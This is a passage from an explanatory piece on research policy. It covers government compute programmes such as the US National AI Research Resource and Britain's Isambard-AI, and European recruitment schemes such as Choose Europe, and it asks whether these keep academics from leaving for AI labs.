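Governments have also started to buy computing power for academics. In 2024, the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which lets researchers apply for time on public and donated commercial systems. In 2025, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 AI chips.

If 100 research groups shared Isambard-AI equally, each would have 54 chips. That is plenty for many academic experiments but far too little to train a leading language model. Public computers could therefore help universities keep researchers who need moderate computing power, but not those who want to work on the largest models. There is no good evidence yet on whether researchers with access to these systems are less likely to leave, though allocating some computing time by lottery would provide it.

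European governments have focused on recruiting academics from abroad, particularly after the American grant cuts of 2025. In May 2025, the European Commission announced Choose Europe, a €500 million package for 2025 to 2027. Aix-Marseille University in France set aside €15 million for about 20 researchers and received almost 300 applications.

There is plenty of interest, but €500 million is not much for a continent. At €1 million for each researcher and a small team, it would fund 500 such teams across all subjects. The schemes also appeal mostly to people who already want an academic career and are unhappy with conditions in the United States. Someone who moves from an American university to Marseille adds to French science without changing the total number of academics. To draw people back from AI labs, Europe would have to compete with the labs' pay and computing power, which relocation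 grants don't do.
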